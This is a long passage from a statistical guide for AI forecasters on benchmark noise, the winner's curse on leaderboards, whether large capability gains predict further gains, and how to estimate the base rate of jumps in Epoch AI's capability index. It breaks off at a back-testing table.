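Averaging over several runs reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference in scores must typically reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps this much because pairing removes most of the error from the choice of questions, and most of the remaining error is usually variation in answers between runs.

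Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement four times out of five takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These figures cover only the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, so even a difference established with 36 runs might not hold on new tasks.

### The winner's curse

The standard error describes the noise in a system's score when the system was picked before anyone saw that score. A record holder is picked because it scored highest, so its score tends to overstate its true performance, an effect called the winner's curse.

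If five systems all have a true score of 78% on a 500-task benchmark, each measured score has a standard error of 1.85 points. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, half of the variance is shared and moves all five scores together. The other half is independent for each system, with an SD of 1.85 × √0.5 = 1.31 points.

If five systems each have an expected score of 78%, a typical set of results would be 79.6%, 78.6%, 78.0%, 77.4% and 76.4%. Each system's score is unbiased, since it was as likely to be lucky as unlucky. But the leaderboard puts the luckiest system first, and its 79.6% becomes the headline result. On a fresh test, that system's expected score would still be 78%.

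The highest of five draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.16 SDs above the mean, so the expected overstatement is 1.16 × 1.31, or 1.5 points. This overstatement grows with the number of competitors.

| Equally good systems | Average top score | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 78.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 80.0% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 80.4% | 2.4 |

The winner's curse is much smaller when one model is clearly ahead, because that model would have come first without any luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two models that take a 500-task test and whose luck is independent. When their true scores are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winning score is too high by 1.2 points on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. When their true scores are 50% and 60%, the winning score is too high by less than 0.01 points on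 average.

### Correcting the top of a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement from the leaderboard's own data. Their method requires a table that shows how every model did on every task. From the N tasks, a computer draws a smaller random sample of m, allowing repeats, and ranks all the models again. It then compares the new winner's score in the sample with the same model's score on the full test. Over thousands of samples,

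estimated overstatement = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the sample − its score on all N tasks)

For SWE-bench Verified, each sample contained m = 268 of the N = 500 tasks. Samples of 500 would preserve too much of the observed ranking, even though some of the gaps between models with similar scores are due to luck. Smaller samples are noisier, so these models change places more often, as they would on a fresh test. Multiplying the result by √(m/N), here 0.73, scales it back to the noise of the full benchmark.

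The method assumes that the set of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from the same population. It makes no assumption about how the models' results on a task are related. The proof also requires models to fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues present this requirement as an idealisation.

Applying the correction to 14 benchmarks showed that top scores were overstated by 0.09 to 3.86 points, seven of them by more than 1 point. Grouping models whose plausible ranks overlapped put more than one model in the leading group on 12 of the benchmarks.

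| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated overstatement in points | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
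| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The two largest adjustments are for tests with only 50 tasks. The telecom test is also fairly short, but it has a clear leader and needs little correction.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI now considers flawed, had 173 entries in February 2026, with two tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. In the resampled leaderboards, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed model came first 26% of the time. The record rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points.

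That comparison is a reason to doubt small records, but it does not show that seven of them were false. The estimate is for the leaders in February 2026, and each earlier record had its own competitors and its own overstatement. A rise is also the difference between two records, so their errors partly cancel.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, used one half to choose the leader, and scored it again on the other half. Over 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, and found that the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21.

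The correction removed much less of the random error. In the simulation, the typical (root-mean-square) error in a single winning score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. A corrected record is right on average but can still be wrong by a point or two.

Pulling each score towards the average of the whole leaderboard, much as Kelley's formula does, removed only 22% of the overstatement. A likely reason is that the 173 entries range from very weak to very strong, so the benchmark has high reliability across all of them but separates the leaders poorly.

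The correction can also go too far. In the example with true scores of 50% and 60%, it subtracted nearly 0.2 points from a winner that needed almost no adjustment. The result depends on the sample size as well. With much smaller samples, the estimate for the top position on SWE-bench Verified rises from 1.1 points to 1.9. (The 0.90 in the table is lower than 1.1 because it averages the adjustments for the two tied positions.)

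The method does not account for contamination or selective reporting. If a developer runs a system ten times and publishes the best result, the score is subject to a winner's curse, but the leaderboard shows only one entry. With an SD of 1.5 points between runs, the published score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

### What this means for changes in the record

Since the old and new records both tend to be too high,

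average measured rise = true difference + overstatement of the new record − overstatement of the old record

If both overstatements are 0.9 points, they cancel. But if the number of equally good systems at the top grows from five to ten, the overstatement in the earlier example grows from 1.5 points to 2.0, so the record rises by half a point without any progress.

Selection bias can also make a large jump look smaller than it is. Suppose that selection among many competing systems has inflated the old record by 1 point, and a much better system then beats it by 10. The new system didn't need luck to win, so its score has almost no selection bias, and the measured jump is on average about 1 point smaller than the true difference between the two systems. But if the forecaster noticed this jump because it was the largest among dozens of benchmarks, the winner's curse applies to the jump itself,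 and the measured change is probably too large.

Even when the biases cancel, the random error remains. The paired standard error of about 1.6 points in the earlier example is twice the median rise in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025.

A record can't fall, so a series of records leaves out the lower scores that would help show how noisy the test is. If 20 equally good systems take a test one after another, the second has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Ignoring ties, luck alone would produce an average of about 2.6 new records after the first score.

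Real progress can go unseen after a lucky record. Suppose a system with a true score of 78% sets a record of 80%, with 2 points of luck that no other system shares. A system that is truly 1 point better has an expected score of 79%. If its own luck has an SD of 1.3 points, it has only a 22% chance of beating the record. A system that is truly 3 points better will raise the record by about 1 point on average.

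To estimate the noise, the forecaster therefore needs repeated runs or the scores of all entries, including those that failed to set a record.

### How to report a change with its uncertainty

A forecaster can turn two scores into a usable measurement of change as follows.

1. Check that both systems took the same version of the test with the same harness, settings and computing resources. If they did not, retest one of them or treat the scores as separate series.
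2. Average each system's results over all available runs, and state how many there were.
3. Calculate the paired standard error from the results on each question, allowing for groups of related questions. If only total scores are available, use the standard error of one score as an approximation. For a composite such as the ECI, start from its published intervals.
4. If either score was a record, estimate its overstatement and give the change with and without the correction.
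5. List faulty questions, possible contamination and selective reporting separately, since the interval does not include them.

Suppose the record on a 500-task benchmark rises from 74.0% to 79.2%, with each system run once in the same harness. The new system solves 53 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 27 that the old one solves. The measured change is 5.2 points with a standard error of 1.8, which gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 8.7 points. If the old record was 1.2 points too high and the new one was 0.9 points too high, the corrected change is 5.5 points. The measured change counts as a jump if the threshold is 5 points. The new system is probably better, but the true improvement may be much smaller than 5 points.

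## Checking whether a large gain foretells another

After a jump, some forecasters expect another large gain and others expect a pause. Past data can show which happens more often. The test requires scores from three successive models on the same set of tasks. For each task, the forecaster calculates the gain from the first model to the second and the gain from the second to the third, then correlates the two gains across tasks.

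### What the correlation should be

A task's true gain has three parts: the average gain on all tasks, a lasting difference in pace (some tasks improve faster than others at every step), and an unpredictable part that is new each time. The measured gains also contain noise:

first gain = average + pace + surprise₁ + noise₂ − noise₁

next gain = average + pace + surprise₂ + noise₃ − noise₂

The second model's noise appears in both lines with opposite signs. If that model was lucky on a task, the first gain is too large and the next is too small by the same amount. Let S be the variance of the lasting differences in pace. As before, T is the variance of the unpredictable true changes and N that of the noise. If the parts are independent, the two gains have a covariance of S − N, and each has a variance of S + T + 2N. Therefore

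correlation = (S − N) / (S + T + 2N)

| What varies between tasks | S | T | N | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Noise and moderate surprises | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Noise and large surprises | 0 | 10 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Pace and noise, equally | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly pace | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.38 |

Kane and Staiger applied the version with S = 0 to school scores. In North Carolina, changes in fourth-grade maths scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the next year's changes. They multiplied this by −2 to get the share of the variance in changes that does not last, 74%.

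A correlation of zero can mean either that true surprises are much larger than everything else or that pace and noise cancel out. Comparing gains that share no measurement separates the two explanations. For example, the covariance between the gain from the first model to the second and the gain from the third to the fourth is S alone. In North Carolina, changes more than one year apart had correlations below 0.05 in either direction, so hardly any schools improved persistently faster than others. Similarly, Linn and Haug (2002) found that Colorado schools' reading gains from year 1 to year 2 had almost no correlation with their gains from year 3 to year 4. The correlation would also be zero if every gain were real and permanent, provided that no school kept gaining faster than the rest, so it doesn't show that the changes are unstable, although Linn and Haug cite it as evidence that they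 are.

A forecaster who has only three models can get the same separation by calculating the first gain on half of the questions and the next gain on the other half.

### The 2022 test on language models

In the LessWrong post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance (2022) applied the test to large language models. Researchers already knew that models' average error falls predictably as they grow. Vance hoped to forecast performance on individual tasks the same way, and expected easy tasks to improve quickly at every step and hard ones to improve slowly.

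The data came from published results for three model families. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and DeepMind also trained smaller versions. Chinchilla is a later DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and PaLM is a Google model in three sizes. The tasks came from BIG-bench and from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects.

| First gain | Next gain | Tasks | Finding |
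|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gopher to 7 billion | 7 billion to 280 billion | BIG-bench | Correlation near zero |
| Small Gopher to 7 billion | 7 billion to 280 billion | MMLU | Correlation near zero |
| Smaller Gopher to full Gopher | Gopher to Chinchilla | Gopher's tasks | Correlation near zero |
| PaLM 8 billion to 62 billion | 62 billion to 540 billion | BIG-bench | R² = 0.04 |
| PaLM 8 billion to 62 billion | 62 billion to 540 billion | 30 language tasks | Much the same |

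Vance concluded that recent improvement on a task gives "exactly zero predictive power" for the next model's improvement. The PaLM data support a slightly weaker claim. R² is the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.04 means a correlation of either 0.2 or −0.2. One reader who looked at the data thought the correlation was positive.

One comparison, which a reader suggested, used only the smallest Gopher models and gave a clearly negative correlation. Tasks that improved quickly up to 1 billion parameters tended to improve slowly from there to 7 billion. Vance attributed this to noise, because models this small were mostly guessing. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports results that fit this explanation. On a formal logic test where guessing earns 25%, the three smaller models scored 17.5%, 26.2% and 18.3%, in order of size, and the full Gopher scored 35.7%.

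Several readers suspected that using percentages obscured a relationship, so Vance repeated the Gopher comparison in log-odds. The correlation was still about zero. For MMLU, Vance also subtracted 14 points, the lowest score of any model on any subject, from every score to reduce the effect of guessing. Ceiling effects were also unlikely to explain the lack of correlation, since few scores exceeded 90%.

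### The dispute over noise

The most detailed criticism came from the writer Gwern, who argued that the comparison was too noisy to reveal any pattern. Scores depended on the choice of questions, and training the same model again would also have changed them. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), so nobody knows how much its score on each task would vary between training runs. Another reader noted that many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions.

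Gwern also objected to treating 62 tasks as 62 observations when they all came from the same few models. He argued that dividing the tasks into single questions would not produce 100,000 observations. He is partly right. Related tasks, such as MMLU's several physics exams, probably rise and fall together, so 62 tasks contain less information than 62 independent ones. Adding tasks also cannot show whether the result would hold for other models. But an unusually good training run that raised every score equally would not affect the correlation, which depends only on differences between tasks.

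Vance replied that noise should produce a negative correlation, not zero. Vance simulated 60 tasks, varying the size of the differences in pace relative to the noise, and found that a correlation of exactly zero was unusual. It would be a strange coincidence if pace and noise cancelled out in every comparison.

This reply leaves out the effect of T. The simulation, as Vance describes it, varied S and N but had no counterpart to T. Without T, the formula gives a correlation of zero only when S equals N. When T is much larger than both, the correlation is close to zero even if S and N differ. For example, if T is ten times N and S is zero, the expected correlation is −1/12, or about −0.08. With 60 independent tasks, chance alone moves a correlation by up to about 0.25 either way in 95% of cases, so 60 tasks are too few to distinguish −0.08 from zero. Detecting the difference four times out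 of five would take about 1,100 tasks.

The published MMLU scores allow a rough check with real numbers. When two gains differ in spread and S is zero, the expected correlation is

correlation = −N / (SD of first gain × SD of next gain)

From the 7-billion model to Gopher, gains in the first 18 subjects in alphabetical order had an SD of 13.4 points. From Gopher to Chinchilla, gains across all 57 subjects averaged 7.0 points with an SD of 5.0. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a variance of 24 squared points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two models on the same questions has about the same variance, so each model contributes about 12 squared points of noise. Gopher's score is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second, so its noise gives an expected correlation of −12/(13.4 × 5.0), or −0.18. The correlation would be closer to zero for subjects with more questions.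 The margin of error for a correlation across 57 tasks is 0.26.

For a subject with 100 questions, noise could therefore account for 24 of the 25 squared points of variance in the gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. The test would still probably not detect it, because the true differences between tasks in the earlier step were large enough to hide the reversal. Vance's reply does not rule out noise as a major part of the later gains.

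The study is better evidence against strong momentum. If noise is small, a correlation below 0.26 means that lasting differences in pace account for at most about a quarter of the variance in gains. Noise could hide a larger share, as another reader suggested in describing the near-zero results as just enough signal to offset the noise.

### Reversals and persistence that noise does not explain

Other readers proposed that each task follows an S-shaped curve, with a long period of failure, a rapid rise and a plateau. The models in the study differed so much in size that a task could go through its whole rise between one model and the next. Suppose that one task goes from 20% to 85% to 90%, and another from 20% to 30% to 80%. The first task gains 65 points and then 5, while the second gains 10 and then 50. The task with the larger first gain has the smaller next gain, even though the scores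 contain no noise. A negative correlation therefore does not prove that the first gain was luck. Comparing models closer in size would help, because a gradual rise would then extend over several steps and produce a positive correlation.

Noise can also look persistent. Kane and Staiger found that, in the largest schools, changes in combined second- and fifth-grade scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with the next year's changes. For combined fourth- and fifth-grade scores, the correlation was only about −0.15. The children in an unusually strong fourth grade are in the fifth grade a year later, so the school's luck lasts for two years. Successive AI models usually answer the same questions, which has a similar effect. If the questions happen to suit a new training method, every later model that uses the method keeps the advantage, and this luck looks like lasting progress.

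### Repeating the test on recent models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the test on many tasks across several generations of models, though two come close. One of them, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), divides the gains between generations into solving new tasks, solving tasks with fewer tokens, and solving them more consistently. It found that gains in consistency were more widespread than gains in efficiency, which depended on the benchmark. This does not show whether a task with a large gain in one generation has another in the next.

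*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) looks at improvement within long runs on 71 tasks. Models' results on other benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.45 with their final scores, but only 0.19 with how often they were still improving near the end of a run. Strong models did not necessarily keep improving, although improvement during a run may have little to do with improvement from one model to the next.

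A forecaster can at least run the test on a single product line. Epoch AI's September 2026 data include seven models in Anthropic's Claude Opus line, which give six changes in the ECI from one model to the next.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.02 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.44 | 1.42 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.97 | 5.53 | 18.2 |
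| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 154.98 | 5.01 | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.93 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.73 | 1.80 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.59 | 3.86 | 24.7 |

Pairing each gain with the next gives five pairs, starting with 1.42 and 5.53, then 5.53 and 5.01. Their correlation is −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to 0.86, so the data are compatible with both a strong tendency for small gains to follow large ones and a strong tendency for large gains to follow large ones. Adjusting for the time between releases changes the correlation to −0.31, with an interval nearly as wide.

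Short series also bias the correlation between neighbouring gains towards negative values. For six gains in random order, it averages −0.17 (calculated around the mean of all six), because when one gain is above the mean, the others must average below the mean. The Opus result is therefore no evidence of reversal.

The uncertainty in the scores is not enough to determine what correlation to expect between consecutive gains. Epoch AI's published intervals imply a standard error of about 1.3 points per model. If these errors were independent, noise would make up 85% of the variance in the six gains, and the expected correlation would be −0.43. But the errors are probably not independent, because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks, and the more error the models share, the closer the expected correlation is to zero.

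The correlation between successive gains can depend heavily on one result. It is −0.61 for OpenAI's main models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol. GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points below GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 then scored higher than GPT-5. Without that first pair of successive gains, the correlation is +0.61.

A forecaster would need about 55 pairs of gains to distinguish even the schools' correlation of −0.37 from zero. Anthropic released these Opus models about ten weeks apart on average, so a single model line would take more than ten years to provide that many. Checking whether some tasks improve persistently faster than others also requires data on many tasks, because a single series has only one average pace.

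### Using the correlation in a forecast

If successive gains have about the same spread, the forecast for the next one is

expected next gain = usual gain + correlation × (last gain − usual gain)

Suppose that gains on a benchmark average 5 points with an SD of 5, and that the latest gain was 15. If gains follow a bell curve, the chance that the next gain will be at least 10 points depends heavily on the correlation between successive gains.

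| Correlation | Expected next gain | Chance of gaining 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0 | 1% |
| −0.25 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 0 | 5 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 30% |

If successive gains are negatively correlated, the forecaster should lower the probability of a second jump. If the correlation comes from noise, the latest score is probably too high, and retesting the same model on fresh questions would give a better starting point. If it comes from the task approaching its ceiling, a retest will confirm the score, but the next gain will still be small.

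If the correlation is zero, the latest jump gives no reason to change the probability of another, so the forecaster uses the ordinary baseline of 16%. If the correlation is zero because true surprises are large, the gain is mostly real, and the forecast should add the usual gain to the new score rather than assume a return to the old level.

A positive correlation justifies a higher probability of another large gain, but a single gain is a poor measure of how fast performance on a task improves. The average of several earlier gains is better, because surprises and noise partly cancel out while the lasting difference in pace remains. The higher probability is no longer justified once the task nears its ceiling.

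Forecasters often have too few gains to estimate the correlation, but they can calculate the effect of noise on it from the measured size of the noise. On the 500-task benchmark in the earlier example, the paired standard error of a change was 1.6 points, so the noise variance per score is 1.6²/2, or 1.3. If gains on that benchmark have an SD of 4 points and there is no evidence of lasting differences in pace, the expected correlation is −1.3/16, or −0.08. After a gain 10 points above the usual one, the forecaster would lower the next expected gain by only 0.8 points.

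## Building and testing a baseline from one series

Six or seven gains are too few to show whether jumps follow one another, so the simplest baseline treats all new records alike and counts how many were jumps. Epoch AI's data dated 1 September 2026 contain 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record on release, which gives 12 gains from one record to the next.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Change | Days since last record |
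|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | | |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | none | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 0.29 | 61 |
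| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 0.77 | 47 |

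The threshold is 5 points, as in the sample question about 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise from 145 to 150 increases a model's expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steeper curve, the expected score increases from 48% to 72%.

### Three yearly changes

A forecast for next year would ideally use yearly changes. In mid-March, the record holder was GPT-4 in 2023 (126.19), Claude 3 Opus in 2024 (126.51), o1 in 2025 (142.67) and GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026 (158.55). The record rose by 0.3, 16.2 and 15.9 points in successive years.

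These three values are too few to estimate the average precisely. Their mean is 10.8 points, but the standard 95% interval runs from −12 to 33, which includes impossible values, since a record cannot fall. The three values contain even less information about rare events. If a certain kind of jump happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years would be 86%. If it happened once every five years, the chance would still be 51%.

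The number of jumps also depends on the month in which each year starts. From mid-September to mid-September, the record rose by 10.5 points in the first year and 13.4 in the second. With a threshold of 15 points a year, the March series has two jumps in three years and the September series has none in two.

### Three estimates of the chance of a jump

The 12 changes per record have a mean of 2.15 points and an SD of 1.54. Only o1's step, 6.03 points, reached the threshold.

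The raw count gives 1/12, or 8.3%. Its uncertainty follows from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of jumps in 12 records if each has the same probability p, independently of the others. The lower end of the 95% interval is the p at which one or more jumps would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − (1 − p)¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.2%

The upper end is the p at which one jump or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

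(1 − p)¹² + 12p(1 − p)¹¹ = 0.025, so p = 38%

The data are therefore compatible with one jump in about 500 records and with more than one in three.

A second estimate combines the count with a weak prior, a mild assumption about p before seeing the data. A common choice, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a jump and half an ordinary record:

(1 + 0.5) / (12 + 1) = 11.5%

The prior's main benefit is that it keeps the estimate above 0% when a series contains no jumps. But its average is 50%, far too high for a rare event, and with only 12 records it still pulls the estimate up. A forecaster who had learned from other benchmarks that about 5% of records are jumps, and gave that knowledge the weight of ten records, would get (1 + 0.5)/(12 + 10), or 6.8%.

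The third estimate fits a normal curve to the sizes of the changes:

P(change ≥ 5) = 1 − Φ((5 − 2.15) / 1.54) = 3.2%

This treats the mean and SD as known, but they are estimated from only 12 changes. Using Student's t distribution instead of the normal curve to account for this raises the answer to 5%.

### Why the estimates disagree

The count uses only whether each record's step reached 5 points. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it treats a step of 4.9 points the same as one of 0.3. The normal curve uses the size of every step, so its estimate looks more precise. However, 11 of the 12 steps were 3.2 points or less, and their spread helps estimate the chance of a step above 5 only if the curve has the right shape in that range.

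The normal curve is wrong at the low end because it gives an 8% chance that a new record will be below the old one, which is impossible. An exponential distribution avoids this problem because it starts at zero and falls steadily from there. With the same mean, it gives a 9.8% chance of a step of 5 points or more. Twelve changes are too few to show which curve is better, and the estimated chance of a larger jump depends almost entirely on which one is used.

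| Estimate | 5 points or more | 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 8.3% | 0% |
| Count with weak prior | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Normal curve | 3.2% | 1 in 6 million |
| Exponential curve | 9.8% | 1.0% |

The normal estimate implies one 10-point step every several hundred thousand years at the recent rate of new records. AI data cannot justify that figure, which comes from extending the formula for the curve far beyond any observed step. The raw count of 0% is also unreliable, because 12 records without such a step are compatible with a chance of up to 22% per record. At 22%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such step in 12 records.

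The estimates also depend heavily on o1. Without its step, the mean is 1.80 and the SD is 0.98, and the normal curve's probability of a jump falls from 3.2% to 0.05%. A forecaster working just before o1's release, with only steps like the other 11 as evidence, would have estimated the chance of a jump at one in two thousand.

The estimate depends just as much on where the series starts. It starts with o1-mini because Epoch AI fits a separate trend to reasoning models. But o1-mini beat the previous record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, by 6.64 points, the largest step of any record. Including that step makes 2 jumps in 13 records, or 15%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 45%, and triples the normal estimate to 10%. Leaving it out is defensible for forecasting progress within the era of reasoning models, but wrong for estimating how often something like the arrival of reasoning models happens.

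For a threshold of 5 points, about 10% per record is a sensible baseline, since the raw count, the count with the prior and the exponential curve all give estimates close to it. The normal curve's 3% deserves less weight because its tail depends on an assumption that doesn't fit the data near zero.

### From a record to a year

The 12 records arrived over 635 days, or about seven a year. If each had an 11.5% chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one jump in seven records would be 1 − 0.885⁷, or 58%.

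That is slightly too high, because nobody knows that the chance is 11.5%. If the next record is not a jump, the estimate falls to 1.5/14, or 10.7%, and after another ordinary record to 10.0%. The chance that all seven are ordinary is therefore

11.5/13 × 12.5/14 × 13.5/15 × 14.5/16 × 15.5/17 × 16.5/18 × 17.5/19 = 49.6%

which leaves a 50% chance of at least one jump in the year. With the normal curve's 3.2% per record, the same year has a 20% chance. With the two ends of the binomial interval, it has a chance of 1% or 96%.

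The number of records is also uncertain. Two of the 12 beat the previous record by less than half a point, so a small revision of the scores could remove them. The estimated chance of a jump per record would then rise, even though the models had not changed.

### Comparing the steps with the published intervals

The published intervals should show how much of the variation between steps is noise. A 90% interval on a normal curve is 3.29 standard errors wide, so Claude Fable 5's 6.43-point interval implies a standard error of 1.95. If the errors were independent, the noise variance of each step would be the sum of the squared standard errors of its two scores.

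| Quantity | Variance | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a step, if errors are independent (average) | 3.75 | 1.94 |
| Observed steps | 2.36 | 1.54 |
| Real variation in steps, by subtraction | −1.39 | impossible |

Noise alone should have produced a larger spread than the records show. This is also true of the levels, since the records have an SD of 1.16 points around Epoch AI's trend line, which is less than the typical standard error of a score, 1.46.

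Chance may explain part of the gap, since an SD calculated from 12 steps is uncertain by about a fifth. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the steps should also vary with the time between records, which ranged from 16 to 104 days. At a steady 14 points a year, that variation alone would give the steps an SD of 1.0.

Shared errors are one likely cause. Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two scores have no uncertainty and every other model's interval is relative to them. If the estimated distance between the two is slightly wrong, the whole scale stretches or shrinks, and all the models above GPT-5 move together. The models also share benchmarks, and shared errors mostly cancel when one recent score is subtracted from the next. If uneven timing accounts for a variance of 1.0 and noise for the remaining 1.36, the errors in neighbouring records must have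 a correlation of about 1 − 1.36/3.75, or 0.64.

The series also has a narrower spread because it leaves out every model that scored below the record. Cutting off everything below zero on a normal curve with a mean of 2.15 and an SD of 1.94 reduces the SD to 1.58, almost exactly the observed figure. The comparison is rough, because a model that misses the record also lengthens the wait for the next record. It also attributes the narrowing to selection alone, when selection and uneven timing probably both contribute.

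A forecaster should therefore not treat the published intervals as independent and subtract their noise from the observed spread. The measured steps, noise included, are the right data for a question that resolves on published scores, but a question about true improvement needs a direct estimate of the noise in each step. Epoch AI made its intervals by re-estimating the index on 500 bootstrap samples (random resamplings of its data). Calculating a step within each sample and measuring the spread of the 500 results would provide that estimate, because the shared errors would cancel.

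Epoch AI has since replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian model, which produces a probability distribution for the scores. The new method allows direct comparisons between AI models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

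### Two records that the trend had not seen

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Epoch AI had taken its data, so Astra's score is a fair test of a forecast from the table. The simplest projection starts at Claude Fable 5 and adds 14 points a year for 86 days:

162.48 + 14 × 86/365 = 165.8

Lee gives Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The projection missed by 0.2 points, while a forecast of no change since June would have missed by 3.5.

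The comparison is inexact because the two scores come from different editions of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 in the 1 September table and 162 in Lee's later figures, so re-estimation had added about a point. Astra led Sol by 4 points in the later edition. Adding that lead to Sol's earlier score puts Astra at about 165 on the projection's scale, slightly below the projected score.

By November, Astra's published score had moved much further, to 169. Bogaart and colleagues also report a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. They say the switch to the Bayesian model moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it may not explain all of Astra's 3-point rise.

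| Record | Projection from June | Epoch AI's trend | 90% prediction interval | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 165.8 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 166, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 168.3 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 174 |

Epoch AI's researchers calculated the prediction interval by refitting the trend to each of the 500 bootstrap samples, adding the scatter of records around each line, and combining the 500 resulting distributions. The upper end of the interval for 9 November, interpolated here between the weekly values, is almost exactly Fable 5.2's score. About one new record in 20 should land above such an interval, so the result is unusual but not strong evidence against the trend. A one-point revision would move the score clearly inside or outside the interval.

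Whether Fable 5.2 made a jump is uncertain because the scores are rounded to whole numbers. Its lead over Astra is 174 − 169 = 5 points, but the unrounded gap could be anywhere between 4 and 6. The threshold for a jump is 5.0, so settling the question requires the full data file.

The earlier steps were smaller on Lee's figures. Claude Fable 5.1 raised the record to 164, and two days later Astra raised it by about 2 points to 166. The three new records hardly change the baseline. If the first two were ordinary and Fable 5.2 was a jump, the count becomes 2 in 15, and the estimate with the weak prior rises from 11.5% to 15.6%. If all three were ordinary, the estimate falls to 9.4%.

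### Back-testing on earlier records

A forecaster does not have to wait for new models. A back-test hides the later part of a series, makes the forecasts that would have been possible at the time, and compares them with what happened. An expanding window makes the best use of a short series:

1. Fit the baseline to the first few changes, here the four up to o3-pro.
2. Forecast the next change without looking at it.
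3. Score the forecast, add the change to the data, fit the baseline again and forecast the next one.
4. Run at least one very simple rival forecast on the same dates.

Applying this to the ECI table gives eight forecasts, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Four simple methods of predicting the size of the next step had these average errors.

| Forecast of the next step | Average error in points |
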